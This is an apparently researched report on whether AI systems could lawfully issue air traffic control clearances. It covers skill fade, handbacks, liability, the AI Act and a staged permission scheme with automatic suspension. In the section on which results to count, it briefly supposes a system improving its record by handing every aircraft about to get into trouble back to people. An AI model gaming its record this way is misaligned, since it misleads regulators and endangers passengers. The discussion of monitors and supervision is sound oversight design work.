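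The blank-screen test is weak evidence that being out of the work slows controllers down, and somewhat better evidence that it makes their plans worse. When controllers had to find conflicts themselves, they issued 59% of clearances within 30 seconds, compared with 49% when the software found them. But in the hour-long runs alone, Mercer and colleagues found almost no difference (53% and 51%). The average time was even longer when controllers found the conflicts themselves (68 seconds against 45), although chance could explain this. Part of the reason is that a controller who has been following the traffic may wait on purpose, to fit a clearance into a larger plan. Those who had faced a blank screen seemed to choose simpler, cruder solutions.

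*Situation Awareness Prompts* (Kim, Borst and Mulder, 2022) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which eight staff and students supervised automated traffic and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After 7 or 29 minutes, an alarm sounded, the automation stopped, and the participants had to control the whole sector of about 12 aircraft by themselves. Harder questions, such as whether one aircraft needed to overtake another, led to smaller peaks in workload after the failure than easier ones, but safety did not clearly improve. None of the participants was a professional controller, and all the aircraft flew at one height. Each person also had four failures in 88 minutes and knew that failures would come. A supervisor whose system last failed eight months ago would probably be much less prepared.

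Partial automation can also be worse than either extreme. *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*, by Mercer, Homola and colleagues, describes a 2012 NASA simulation with four levels of automation. Of 2,323 predicted conflicts, 25 ended in a loss of separation, and 15 of those occurred at the second-highest level, where software suggested solutions but controllers were still responsible for separation. At the highest level, the software solved most routine conflicts itself and passed those that needed large detours to controllers. The highest level had no more losses than the lowest, even though it had twice the traffic.

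This is some of the best evidence in favour of automating separation, but it does not isolate the effect of automation. Traffic rose with each level of automation, and everyone worked through the levels in the same order, so they had the most practice by the last one. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) attributes both losses of separation at the highest level to flaws in the simulation. In one, someone playing a pilot failed to follow a clearance. Real pilots sometimes do that too, so it seems too generous to discount that loss. The researchers had also not yet run controlled tests of irregular events, such as pilots asking to change altitude because of turbulence.

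Controllers in the same simulation supervised the software very differently. They could block it from sending instructions to an aircraft, and did so 100 times, for almost two minutes on average. One controller often acted before the software did and did not always trust its solutions. Another left most of the work to it and never rated the workload above 2 out of 6. Their sectors differed, which explains part of the contrast. Still, the results of a test with one or two supervisors could depend more on their personalities than on the system.

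Most evidence on fading skill comes from outside air traffic control. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of cockpit automation, cites a 2014 analysis of 18 studies in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload, but also reduced people's awareness of the situation and their manual skill. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how quickly controllers lose the ability to run a busy sector. Until someone does, any figure is a guess, and a provider that introduces AI control should test its controllers regularly, starting beforehand.

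The same review mentions an experiment in which a medium level of automation made up for the awareness people lost under full automation. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues (2026) are studying adaptive automation, which adjusts the amount of help to the demand and is meant to keep controllers engaged. A simpler measure would be for controllers to run the sector themselves one night a week and practise hard traffic in a simulator. This would give up part of the savings. It would also mean that people handle some traffic that the AI system might handle more safely, which is justified only if the practice improves their takeovers.

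### A better AI in a less safe system

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a service handles one million hours of traffic, 95% of them easy and 5% hard. Human controllers make one serious error per 100,000 easy hours and one per 10,000 hard hours:

950,000 / 100,000 + 50,000 / 10,000 = 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 errors.

An AI system now takes over the easy hours and makes half as many errors there. It hands every hard hour back to people. Because they get less practice, their error rate in hard hours doubles:

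4.75 + 10 = 14.75 errors.

The AI is twice as safe as human controllers at every task it handles, but the service as a whole is slightly less safe. Testing the AI only on those tasks would show just the improvement.

The result depends on how much skill people lose. With these figures, the service becomes less safe once the human error rate in hard hours rises by more than 95%. If that rate nearly tripled, the service would be less safe even if the AI system made no errors in easy hours. If it rose by only 20%, total errors would be 10.75, a large improvement. The handbacks also add errors. If the million hours include 1,000 handbacks and one in 500 causes an error, that adds two errors to the total.

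One possible response is to let the AI keep some of the hard hours. Suppose it handles half of them as well as people once did, and people handle the rest at the doubled error rate. The total is 4.75 + 2.5 + 5 = 12.25 errors. But people would have even less practice, and the hours left to them would probably be the hardest. Widening the AI's domain is safer only if the AI improves faster than the controllers' skills decline.

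### Events that nobody foresaw

Some critics think the most difficult situations will always require human controllers. In Freethink's *Aerospace engineer explains why AI can't replace air traffic controllers*, an engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing describes a small aircraft whose instruments can't confirm that its wheels are down. The controller has the pilot fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, says they seem to be down and calls out the fire trucks just in case. The engineer argues that technology can do only what its designers planned for, and that controllers contribute most to safety when conditions are at their worst. The experts interviewed by Scientific American similarly worry about emergencies that differ from past flight data.

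This objection is strong against a rule-based program like Hawk but weaker against newer AI models, which learn from a wide range of material and can respond sensibly to requests their designers didn't specify. General-purpose models have improved greatly in the few years since the article called adapting to unplanned events a weakness of "today's AI". Human controllers also sometimes get it wrong in a strange emergency, even with training, checklists and colleagues to rely on.

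A flexible model could also be more dangerous than a rigid one if it improvises a bad answer instead of calling for help. The language models that Ghazanfari and colleagues tested often gave wrong instructions, but they had no radar picture, so it is still unclear whether a system with full information would do the same.

A test could largely settle whether an AI system performs only planned functions. After the developer had frozen the system, people with no link to the developer would write new emergencies, such as a crew suspecting wing damage and asking whether another aircraft could come close enough to look. The system and experienced controllers would face these emergencies, along with familiar ones such as a radio failure, in the same simulator. Assessors would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. If the system did well on the familiar emergencies but much worse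 than the controllers on the new ones, the claim that it performs only planned functions would stand. If it matched the controllers on both, the claim would be wrong, at least for emergencies of that kind.

Assessors should record whether the system solved the problem, called a person in time, or carried on confidently with a bad plan. A system that always calls in time may be good enough for level 2B or 3A, but at 3B there is nobody to call. The number of events also matters because, by the rule of three, a system that handles 60 new events without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 5%. With 300 events, that limit falls to 1%. No test can include an event that nobody can imagine, so even a perfect score would not fully answer the objection.

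### Which results belong in the comparison

The comparison with human controllers should cover the whole service, including the people who take over from the AI system. A loss of separation ten minutes after a handback should count against the AI arrangement, even though a person was in control by then. Otherwise a developer could improve the system's record by making it hand over every aircraft that was about to get into trouble. Testers could follow the traffic for 30 minutes after each handback and compare it with similar traffic that people had controlled throughout.

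A regulator also needs to know how often the system left its operating domain without detecting it, and how much time it gave the controller to take over when it did detect it. Testers should report the slowest 5% of times controllers took to issue a first safe clearance, alongside the time available in each case. Needless handbacks also matter because they teach controllers to ignore the alarm. The controllers in the test should have supervised the system for months and should not know when a handback is coming. Testers should measure their manual skill before and after those months.

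The more often an AI hands back control in service, the more handbacks its test must include. If conditions in the night sector exceed the AI's limits 1,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate means ten failed handbacks a year. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 handbacks without a failure. At 20 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours in a simulator, or ten hours each for 100 controllers, which a provider could fund. A system that needed help only 20 times a year would pose less risk at the same failure rate, but its supervisors would have much less practice at taking over.

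## What present law allows, and who answers for an error

The main international, European, British and American rules don't explicitly forbid a computer from issuing a clearance. Most were written without that possibility in mind, so they either leave open who or what makes the decision or assume that a person does. A provider with a good AI system would therefore face gaps in the law rather than a ban. These gaps cause the most trouble after an accident, because courts usually decide who pays by asking which person or organisation made a mistake.

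### The Chicago Convention and its annexes

Nearly every state has joined the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind international civil aviation. In Article 28, each state undertakes, "so far as it may find practicable," to provide air navigation facilities in its territory and to follow common standards. The state may pass the work to a company or to another country's provider. The article does not specify whether people or software keep the aircraft apart.

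Annex 1 to the convention, which sets the detailed standards for licences, is written for human controllers. It requires them to be at least 21, medically fit and able to speak the language used on the radio. State employees may work without a licence, but only if they meet the same requirements, which no computer can. However, states may depart from a standard if they notify the International Civil Aviation Organization. European rules already depart from the age requirement by letting controllers start at 18, so Annex 1 alone would probably not stop a determined state.

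Annex 11, on air traffic services, requires "air traffic control units" to issue clearances that keep aircraft apart. A unit is a control centre, an approach office or a tower, and the annex doesn't specify who or what inside it must decide. Some passages do assume a person, such as the requirement that the controller listen to each readback and correct any mistake. Software might do this just as well, but a state using it would have to explain how it was complying with a rule that names the controller.

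Under Annex 2, pilots must follow their clearances, but they have final authority over the aircraft and may break the rules if safety makes it absolutely necessary. The annex defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under conditions that a control unit specifies, so a message from software working for that unit would probably bind a pilot as much as one from a controller.

The pilot's final authority is a weak safeguard against a bad clearance. A pilot can refuse to descend into a visible thunderstorm, but usually doesn't know which altitudes the controller has assigned to other aircraft. If a clearance leads towards another aircraft, the crew may learn of it only from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system.

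### European licences and certificates

The EU's civil aviation regulation, 2018/1139, requires air traffic controllers to hold a licence, and Regulation 2015/340 sets the conditions, including training and a medical certificate. These rules are written for humans, but lawyers could disagree about whether they bar software from the job. They may reserve the job for licence holders, which would exclude software, or only require that any person doing it be licensed. On the second reading, software would be equipment, as TCAS is, and other rules would apply to it. No court seems to have decided the question.

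A system at EASA's level 2B, which issues clearances while a controller watches, fits the existing rules better than one at level 3 because a licensed person is still responsible for the sector's traffic. Regulation 2015/340 also lets student controllers instruct real aircraft under an instructor's supervision, so European law already accepts clearances that no fully licensed person approved individually. At level 3B, no licensed person is responsible for the traffic, so a regulator would probably need new legislation.

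Regulation 2017/373, on service providers, does not specify who must choose a clearance. Its rules on stress, fatigue and alcohol among controllers imply that a provider employs controllers. Otherwise it regulates changes by requiring the provider to notify the authority of each one and support it with a safety case. If the authority decides to review a change, the provider must wait for approval. A separate regulation, 2023/1768, requires an EASA certificate for equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft. An AI system would almost certainly need this certificate as well as the provider's safety case.

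### British and American rules

The UK kept its own versions of Regulations 2015/340 and 2017/373 when it left the EU, so the same questions arise there. The Transport Act 2000 also requires the licensed en-route provider, a NATS company, to maintain a safe system, but does not specify how much of that system must be human. In 2024 the CAA published a general strategy for AI, based on five principles that the British government had given all regulators: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. These principles help an applicant prepare a case, but they are not an approval route for software that issues clearances.

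In the United States, the FAA both provides air traffic control and regulates it, so no outside authority certifies the provider, as one does in Europe. Federal rules forbid pilots to act against an air traffic control instruction except in an emergency or in response to TCAS. They also define air traffic control as a service operated by the "appropriate authority." Neither rule mentions a human controller. The rules on tower controllers' certificates do refer to people, since they require applicants to be at least 18 and to speak English. Under the FAA's handbook, controllers must also use their best judgment in situations it doesn't cover. The FAA could rewrite the handbook without an act of Congress, but it would have to replace that instruction with one a computer can follow.

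The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It distinguishes AI that developers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service. It also warns against personifying AI, because that obscures which people are responsible. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not give any system authority over traffic.

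| Rule | What it covers | Effect on an AI system that issues clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 28 | The state's duty to provide facilities | Silent |
| Annex 1 | Age, health and skills of controllers | Assumes a human |
| Annex 2 | The pilot's duty to follow clearances, and final authority | Silent |
| Annex 11 | Duties of control units | Mostly silent; assumes a human for readbacks |
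| Regulation 2015/340 (EU and UK versions) | Controllers' licences | Assumes a human; may forbid a system with no licensed supervisor |
| Regulation 2017/373 (EU and UK versions) | Providers and their safety cases | Silent on who decides; assumes the provider employs controllers |
| US rules for pilots | Compliance with instructions | Silent |
| US certificates and handbook | Controllers' qualifications and methods | Assume a human |

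### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as risk management, training data, records, accuracy and human oversight. It affects air traffic control indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's civil aviation regulation. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain detailed aviation rules about AI "safety components". The articles originally amended include those on air traffic service providers and their equipment.

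In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended that instruction to more of the civil aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that seven more articles gained the same paragraph and that aviation keeps its existing authorities and approval procedures. Two of the seven are in the section on air traffic controllers, so the Commission would have to consider the AI Act's requirements if it rewrote the licensing rules to accommodate software.

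The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component to include any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure would endanger them. A system that separates aircraft qualifies on both grounds. The new text excludes components that only improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people. The supplier of a traffic-planning tool might claim this exclusion, but it would have to show that a bad plan would cause only delays.

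The phrase "taken into account" leaves the Commission some freedom, which it may need on human oversight. Franchina (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, quotes a draft of the act under which the overseer must be able to stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The final act contains a similar requirement. Because aircraft keep flying when the software stops, a safe stop in air traffic control has to include a way of separating the flights already in the sector. A system with no overseer would be even harder to reconcile with the act.

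The AI Act's main deadlines do not determine when these requirements will apply to a control centre. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems in listed areas from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. But the listed areas include road traffic and not air traffic, and requirements for aviation must be set through aviation rules. The instruction to the Commission has applied since 27 July 2026, but providers will have no date to work towards until the Commission adopts those rules.

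### EASA's proposal stops at level 2

EASA took the first step towards such rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA expects the notice's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) adds that the proposal is meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which would exclude separating airliners.

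As written, level 2 includes a supervised system that issues its own clearances. But a team at the training company CAE explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal sets broad requirements for all of aviation and does not amend the rules for particular parts of the industry. A provider could use the proposal to assess the software but would still not know whether a licensed controller may supervise two sectors of airspace, or whether a clearance that nobody approved meets the licensing rules.

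EASA planned to answer questions of that kind in a second proposal in 2026. It had not published that proposal by 10 September, when Ryan reported that EASA had also yet to respond to comments on the first, whose comment period had closed in March. The second proposal's requirements for air traffic services are therefore unknown. However, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulations on controllers' licences, service providers and ground equipment among those that EASA intends to amend.

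Level 3 is further away. In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which covers operations where the human user is "either remotely present, or not present". But that paper is guidance and does not change the law. In its September conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but it did not answer the question itself.

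### Überlingen in the courts

The 2002 collision over Überlingen shows how courts have divided responsibility when people, procedures and machines all contributed. Skyguide, the Swiss provider, was controlling that part of German airspace. As in the earlier examples of a night sector, there were few aircraft and only one controller working, who was covering two desks while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had switched off the visual conflict warning and disrupted the telephone lines, so German controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger on their own screens, could not reach Skyguide by phone.

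The controller never stood trial. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees, and in 2007 a court in Bülach convicted four of them of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended prison sentences, and the fourth defendant was fined. The court held them responsible for organising the night's work badly, although none of them had spoken to either aircraft.

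Bashkirian Airlines, which had operated the Tupolev, sued Germany, and in 2006 the regional court in Konstanz held the state responsible for Skyguide's errors. The court treated air traffic control as a sovereign task and found that Germany had never validly transferred it to Switzerland. Germany appealed, and the parties reportedly settled before the appeal was decided.

Relatives of some victims also sued Honeywell and ACSS, which had made the TCAS equipment. Spanish courts held both companies liable for a defective product, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in January 2015, more than twelve years after the collision. The companies had to pay even though the Tupolev's crew would probably have survived if they had obeyed their TCAS. The maker of an AI controller could hardly expect to escape liability just because a person had also made a mistake.

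These rulings come from three countries and don't bind courts elsewhere. But they suggest that several parties would share responsibility for an AI system's error, and that the victims might wait many years to learn how it was divided.

### One wrong clearance

Suppose an AI system at level 2B controls the night sector and sends an aircraft down to 34,000 feet, where another is crossing. The supervising controller has 80 seconds to notice the conflict but misses it. TCAS prevents a collision, but the sudden climb breaks a passenger's hip.

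The passenger's easiest claim is against the airline, even though the airline did nothing wrong. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate injured passengers on international flights without proof of fault, up to a set limit. That limit rose in December 2024 to about 152,000 special drawing rights, or roughly $200,000. The airline can avoid liability above the limit by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. It would then try to recover what it paid from whoever was responsible for the clearance.

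The state is the next possible defendant. Emanuilov and Dheu (2021) note in *Flying High for AI?* that countries usually regard air traffic management as a sovereign activity, so the rules on state liability apply. They warn that AI will make fault and causation harder to prove. German state liability, for example, normally requires that an official culpably breached a duty, and here the only official involved may have done no more than miss a problem for 80 seconds.

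In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a simpler problem, traffic lights that had shown green in conflicting directions. It treated the false green as an unlawful official measure and held the authority liable without fault under a law of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. An automatic clearance into an altitude another aircraft already occupies is a close parallel, but the ruling depended on state law and doesn't settle who would pay for an air traffic control error.

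American law could be harder on the passenger. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for the negligence of "any employee", which doesn't include software, and the act doesn't allow claims without fault. The government admitted liability in December 2025 for the collision near Reagan National partly because a controller had not followed the procedure for visual separation. If an AI system had made the same error, the claimants would have had to show that an employee had negligently tested, configured or supervised it. The act also bars claims over policy choices. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied that protection to the FAA's decisions about how thoroughly to check aircraft designs, and the government could argue that approving an AI system is a similar choice.

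The provider could be liable for its own negligence, whatever the software did. The claimant's lawyers would ask whether the sector was inside the system's operating domain, whether the provider had ignored similar errors, and whether one supervisor was enough. The system's logs would make some of this easier to prove than it was after Überlingen. The provider would have a good defence if it had followed its safety case, but the lawyers could use that document against it if it had not.

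The supervising controller is unlikely to face a large damages claim, because the employer or the state normally pays. A prosecutor or the licensing authority may still investigate the controller. The outcome should depend on whether an attentive controller could have stopped the descent in time. In NASA's blank-screen test, the average controller needed more than half of the 80 seconds available in this case just to issue a clearance, before any pilot had reacted. That would leave very little time to notice the error, especially if no alarm had sounded.

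International services complicate all these claims. For example, the provider may be Swiss, the airspace German, and the supplier may run the model in a third country. Emanuilov and Dheu point out that the law tends to rely on a single responsible actor and a territorial connection, neither of which suits such a network. They add that regulators who certified the system and organisations that set the standards for it might also be liable.

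### When software is a product

The manufacturer's liability changes on 9 December 2026, when the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, starts to apply. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and expressly treats software as a product. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software supplied without a physical product.

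The injured passenger must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the passenger may only need to show that a defect was likely. These rules should reduce the difficulty that Emanuilov and Dheu describe, at least in claims against manufacturers.

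The two sides could still disagree about what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer might argue that its system makes half as many errors as human controllers, so one error doesn't make it defective. The passenger would reply that nobody expects a system for separating aircraft to send one to an altitude another already occupies. The passenger's argument seems stronger when the error comes from a repeatable fault than when the system made a reasonable prediction that turned out wrong. Courts have not yet applied the directive to a case like this.

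A regulator's approval would not in itself protect the manufacturer from liability. The manufacturer can escape liability if the defect came from obeying a legal requirement or, in most countries, if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. It remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. A provider that substantially modifies the system on its own, for example by retraining the model on local traffic, can legally become the manufacturer of the new version.

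The directive also has gaps. It protects individuals, so an airline cannot use it to recover the cost of a damaged aircraft. A provider that writes its own software might argue that the directive doesn't cover it because air traffic control is a public task, not a commercial activity. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is still based on the old directive, so claimants may first have to argue about whether software is a product.

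### Blame without control

Controllers worry that they will be blamed for decisions they did not make, a concern the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) expressed in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). IFATCA's policy is that AI should support controllers' decisions and never replace them, which would rule out legal autonomy. If automation increases anyway, it wants controllers' responsibility to fall in proportion to the level of automation and their ability to intervene. It holds that a controller is not responsible when an automated system's advice leads to a loss of separation. But it expects that a controller who rejects such advice and then has a loss of separation will "most certainly" be held liable in practice.

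Franchina describes how a controller can get into trouble by ignoring correct advice or by following wrong advice. The result could be unfair, because investigators look into incidents and not the errors that controllers prevent. In the earlier example, controllers who checked an AI system's advice stopped 60 bad suggestions, but they accepted 40 others and issued 20 unsafe replacements of their own. An investigator could blame a controller for any of those 40 suggestions or 20 replacements. Nobody would investigate the 60 that controllers stopped, since they caused no incidents.

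European law gives controllers some protection through a principle called just culture. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the legal definition, under which front-line staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. The aim is to get people to report mistakes so that others can learn from them. Just culture protects controllers mainly from their employers and regulators, because the regulation leaves national criminal law in place.

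Baumgartner and Malakis, both controllers, argue that a controller can't judge a strange suggestion from a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow, and that controllers get no formal training in how such systems fail. They hold the organisation responsible for both the opaque system and the training, and say that just culture may need a new definition. The existing definition may work better than they fear. If it judges controllers against their training, one who never learned how the system fails has a good defence.

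Franchina proposes a sliding scale for liability. Courts would apply the usual tests of intent and causation when a person supervises the AI system or when its reasoning is transparent, and would adapt them when it acts autonomously or opaquely. He rejects strict liability (liability without fault) as the general solution. A sliding scale could be fairer to controllers, but victims would have to wait while experts argued about how transparent the system was. It might also subject the 2B supervisor to the usual tests even without a realistic chance to intervene. Holding the provider strictly liable would compensate victims sooner and reduce the pressure to find a guilty controller. The provider could then recover money from the manufacturer.

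Applying IFATCA's principle of proportionate responsibility requires a measure of a controller's ability to intervene, which the handback tests could provide. If only one in ten trained controllers catches a certain kind of error in time in the simulator, it would be unreasonable to call a controller negligent for missing it in service. If 99 in 100 catch it, it is at least fair to ask whether the controller was negligent. The provider would have to run these tests before any accident, because afterwards everyone would know what the controller should have looked at.

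Britain has already passed a law of this kind for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, and an authorised company answers to the regulator instead. If the car signals the person to take over, they become responsible again after a set period. A similar rule for air traffic control could protect supervisors from prosecution for the system's clearances until they accepted control. It would need an exception for a controller who saw a dangerous clearance and deliberately did nothing.

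Without some protection, supervisors may stop reporting the errors they nearly missed. The logs would still record every clearance the system sent, but not that a controller had noticed a dangerous one by chance, with seconds left to correct it.

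## Granting, limiting and withdrawing the permission

A regulator can give an AI system limited authority, check the results, and then extend or withdraw that authority. Human controllers gain authority in much the same way. At each stage, people do less to catch the AI system's mistakes, so the applicant has to prove more before moving on.

### Five stages of authority

| Stage | What the system may do | What the applicant must show before the next stage |
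|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Decides on live traffic, but pilots receive only the controller's clearances | In a simulated copy of the sector, it ensures separation at least as well as controllers given the same traffic, and it detects when it leaves its operating domain |
| Advice | Suggests clearances, which a controller approves or rejects | The suggestions would have met the pass mark without the controller's corrections, and removing approval would not make the service less safe |
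| Veto | Sends each clearance after a short delay unless a controller cancels it | Controllers catch errors planted in simulator tests, rarely need to cancel a real clearance, and can take over without warning |
| General supervision | Sends clearances at once, while a controller follows the traffic and can take over | Several years of good results in several sectors, and an independent safeguard against every kind of error that supervisors caught |
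| No supervision | Controls the sector alone | There is no further stage, but the provider must keep renewing the permission |

Legal autonomy starts at the veto stage, which is level 2B on EASA's scale. General supervision is also 2B while the supervisor follows the traffic, but it becomes 3A if the supervisor only responds to alarms.

A veto is useful only if the controller has time to use it. Suppose each of the night sector's 160 flights needs three clearances, making 480 in five hours, or one every 37.5 seconds. If the system displays each one for 15 seconds before sending it, the controller has a clearance to check 40% of the time. With three times as many clearances, a new one would appear every 12.5 seconds, before the previous one had been sent, and the controller could hardly check them all. The veto stage therefore suits quiet sectors, since in a busy one it would amount to general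 supervision.

The first nights at the veto stage carry a risk that earlier tests cannot rule out, because no pilot has yet followed a clearance from the system that a controller had not approved. The regulator can keep this first period short to limit the harm if the earlier evidence was wrong. Thirty nights produce 1,200 flight hours. Even if the system's loss rate were ten times the illustrative limit of one per 100,000 hours, the chance of any loss of separation in that time would be only 11%. However, thirty nights would reveal little about the loss rate.

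At the last stage, something has to replace the supervisor. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue of EASA's concept paper, describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors the AI in place of a person. If both systems learned from the same radar archive, they may miss the same conflicts. A regulator could replay every error that human supervisors caught and check that the oversight system catches it too. If the supervisors caught very few errors, they may have been unnecessary or inattentive.

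The post also describes a proposed "net safety benefit" rule, which would let a developer whose system makes operations safer overall work to an assurance level one step less demanding, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A developer of a system that separates airliners probably shouldn't count on this allowance. It would also be circular to relax the checks on a system because of a benefit that only those checks can establish.

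### How far human licensing is a model

A European controller's licence allows its holder to work only in the sectors or positions for which it is endorsed, and a controller who moves to others has to train and pass an assessment again. Under Regulation 2015/340, an endorsement lasts three years at most. To keep it, the controller must work a minimum number of hours, take refresher training and pass further assessments. A controller who has been away from the position for longer than a set period of at most 90 days can't simply resume work. The provider can take controllers off duty if it doubts their competence, and the authority can suspend their licences.

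A permission for software can have the same local approval, expiry date, rechecks and provision for suspension as a human controller's. But when a provider suspends one controller, a colleague takes the shift, whereas a fault in an AI system may mean withdrawing it from every sector on the same night. An assessment every few years can be enough for people, who change gradually, but rechecks for a model have to work differently because one update can change its behaviour overnight.

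Some in the industry would like to loosen the link between a licence and a place even for human controllers. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) discusses a licence based on new technology instead of geography, which leaves out local knowledge. A supplier of AI controllers might likewise want one approval for all sectors that use the same equipment. Evidence from one sector would not justify this, since routes, winds and neighbouring sectors differ. But an applicant could reuse much of its software testing in a second sector and might need only a few weeks of shadow operation there.

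### A specimen permission

The permission below would put a system at the veto stage in the night sector. The numbers in the permission, like those for the sector, are illustrative.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Authority | Version 4.2 may send data-link clearances to aircraft in the sector. It displays each one for 15 seconds and sends it unless the controller cancels it. If aircraft would otherwise lose separation within three minutes, it sends the clearance at once and sounds an alarm. |
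| Domain | Midnight to 05:00, 29,000 to 41,000 feet, at most 12 aircraft, one controller on duty for this sector alone, and the other limits that the provider filed before the final test. If staff cannot tell whether a limit holds, they must treat it as exceeded. |
| Measures and margins | On new exercises every three months, the system fails to ensure separation less than 1.5 times as often as rested night controllers using its advice, at 95% confidence. Simulations put its losses of separation below one per 100,000 flight hours. |
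| Handback | The system warns the controller 30 minutes before any limit it can foresee, and otherwise at once, giving the reason. Except in an emergency, its clearances keep aircraft apart for at least 10 minutes without further instructions. Controllers take over in time in at least 99% of unannounced tests. |
| Records | The provider keeps all inputs, predictions, clearances, cancellations, replies, alarms and handbacks for five years, and the regulator can read them directly. Controllers' own reports go into a separate, protected file. |
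| Responsible body | The service provider, through a director named in the permission. The supplier must report faults found elsewhere within 24 hours. |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027. Renewal requires new tests, and a late decision does not extend the permission. |
| New system | Any change to the model, the software that checks its clearances, or a data source creates a new system. It stays in shadow until it has passed all the tests and run for 30 nights. |
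| Automatic suspension | The system contributes to a loss of separation; 52 or more of its clearances in a week fail to ensure separation; it sends a clearance outside its domain; nobody accepts a handback within 15 seconds; records are missing; or the same version develops a dangerous fault in another sector. |

The three-minute exception exists because a 15-second delay can use up the whole margin in an urgent case. In the earlier example of two aircraft flying head-on, the average controller had 12 seconds to spare.

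Even if a single loss of separation is enough to suspend the system, losses alone would reveal a bad system slowly. In the night sector, a system exactly at the limit of one loss per 100,000 hours would have about a 14% chance of being suspended in any year. A system with ten times that loss rate would still have a 23% chance of getting through the year without a loss.

Failures to ensure separation give a much faster warning. If the system normally fails this test in 1% of its clearances, as controllers did in the earlier illustration, the provider should expect about 34 failures a week. Chance alone would produce 52 or more in only about one week in 500. If the failure rate doubled, the first week's count would reach 52 about 98% of the time. Real failures cluster in bad weather, so the provider should use past records to set the threshold.

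Automatic suspension means that nobody has to decide whether to suspend the system. Unless the fault makes the software's clearances dangerous, staff should stop new aircraft from entering the sector and let it empty before switching the software off. The regulator then decides when the system may return. This could take only a few days if a loss of separation turns out to have happened because a pilot climbed without a clearance. Fixed triggers would be particularly useful in the United States, where the FAA would otherwise have to decide whether to suspend its own service.

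In its September conference paper, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance, data drift, cyber threats and misuse after a system enters service. Cyber threats are hard to handle under a permission that covers only one version. If engineers find a security hole in version 4.2, the provider can't safely keep using it, but the corrected version has not passed the tests, so controllers would have to run the sector for at least a month. A regulator could allow a shorter test for a patch if someone other than the supplier confirms that it leaves the model and its checks unchanged.

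### Three imagined applications

One developer applies for the veto stage with a system whose prediction errors ten minutes ahead are half those of experienced controllers, and which finds 99 in 100 conflicts. But nobody has replayed its clearances with different winds and slower pilots to check that they keep aircraft separated. The system qualifies only for the advice stage, and only for part of its output. It can show controllers its predictions and conflict warnings, because they would still choose the clearance themselves. Its suggested clearances should stay in shadow until the developer has tested them. A tired controller may accept a plausible suggestion without checking it, so requiring human approval does not justify showing untested clearances.

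The second system keeps aircraft separated as often as the controllers it would assist, and its developer wants it approved for general supervision. In 200 unannounced handbacks, the supervisors took over too late in 12 cases, or 6%. At that rate, the sector's 20 handbacks a year would produce about one late takeover. Because the system is no better than the controllers at maintaining separation, it offers no safety gain to offset these failures. For now it should be limited to the advice stage, where controllers still make every decision and can carry on if the software stops. Supervisors might take over faster at the veto stage, because they would be looking at each clearance. The developer could test that and apply again.

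In the third case, the developer has very good results, including good handbacks, but they all come from a daytime sector with up to 20 aircraft. It applies to use the same version in the night sector, arguing that a system that can handle 20 aircraft can handle 12. The argument has some force, because the number of aircraft is a large part of the difficulty, but night differs in other ways. Sectors are larger because staff combine them, pilots often get more direct routes, and engineers take equipment out of service for maintenance, as they had at Skyguide on the night of the Überlingen collision. Supervision also differs, with one controller at 3 a.m. instead of two at noon. The system therefore qualifies only for shadow operation in the night sector, however good its daytime record. It could move up quickly if its night results matched its daytime ones, and the application doesn't count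 against any permission it has by day.

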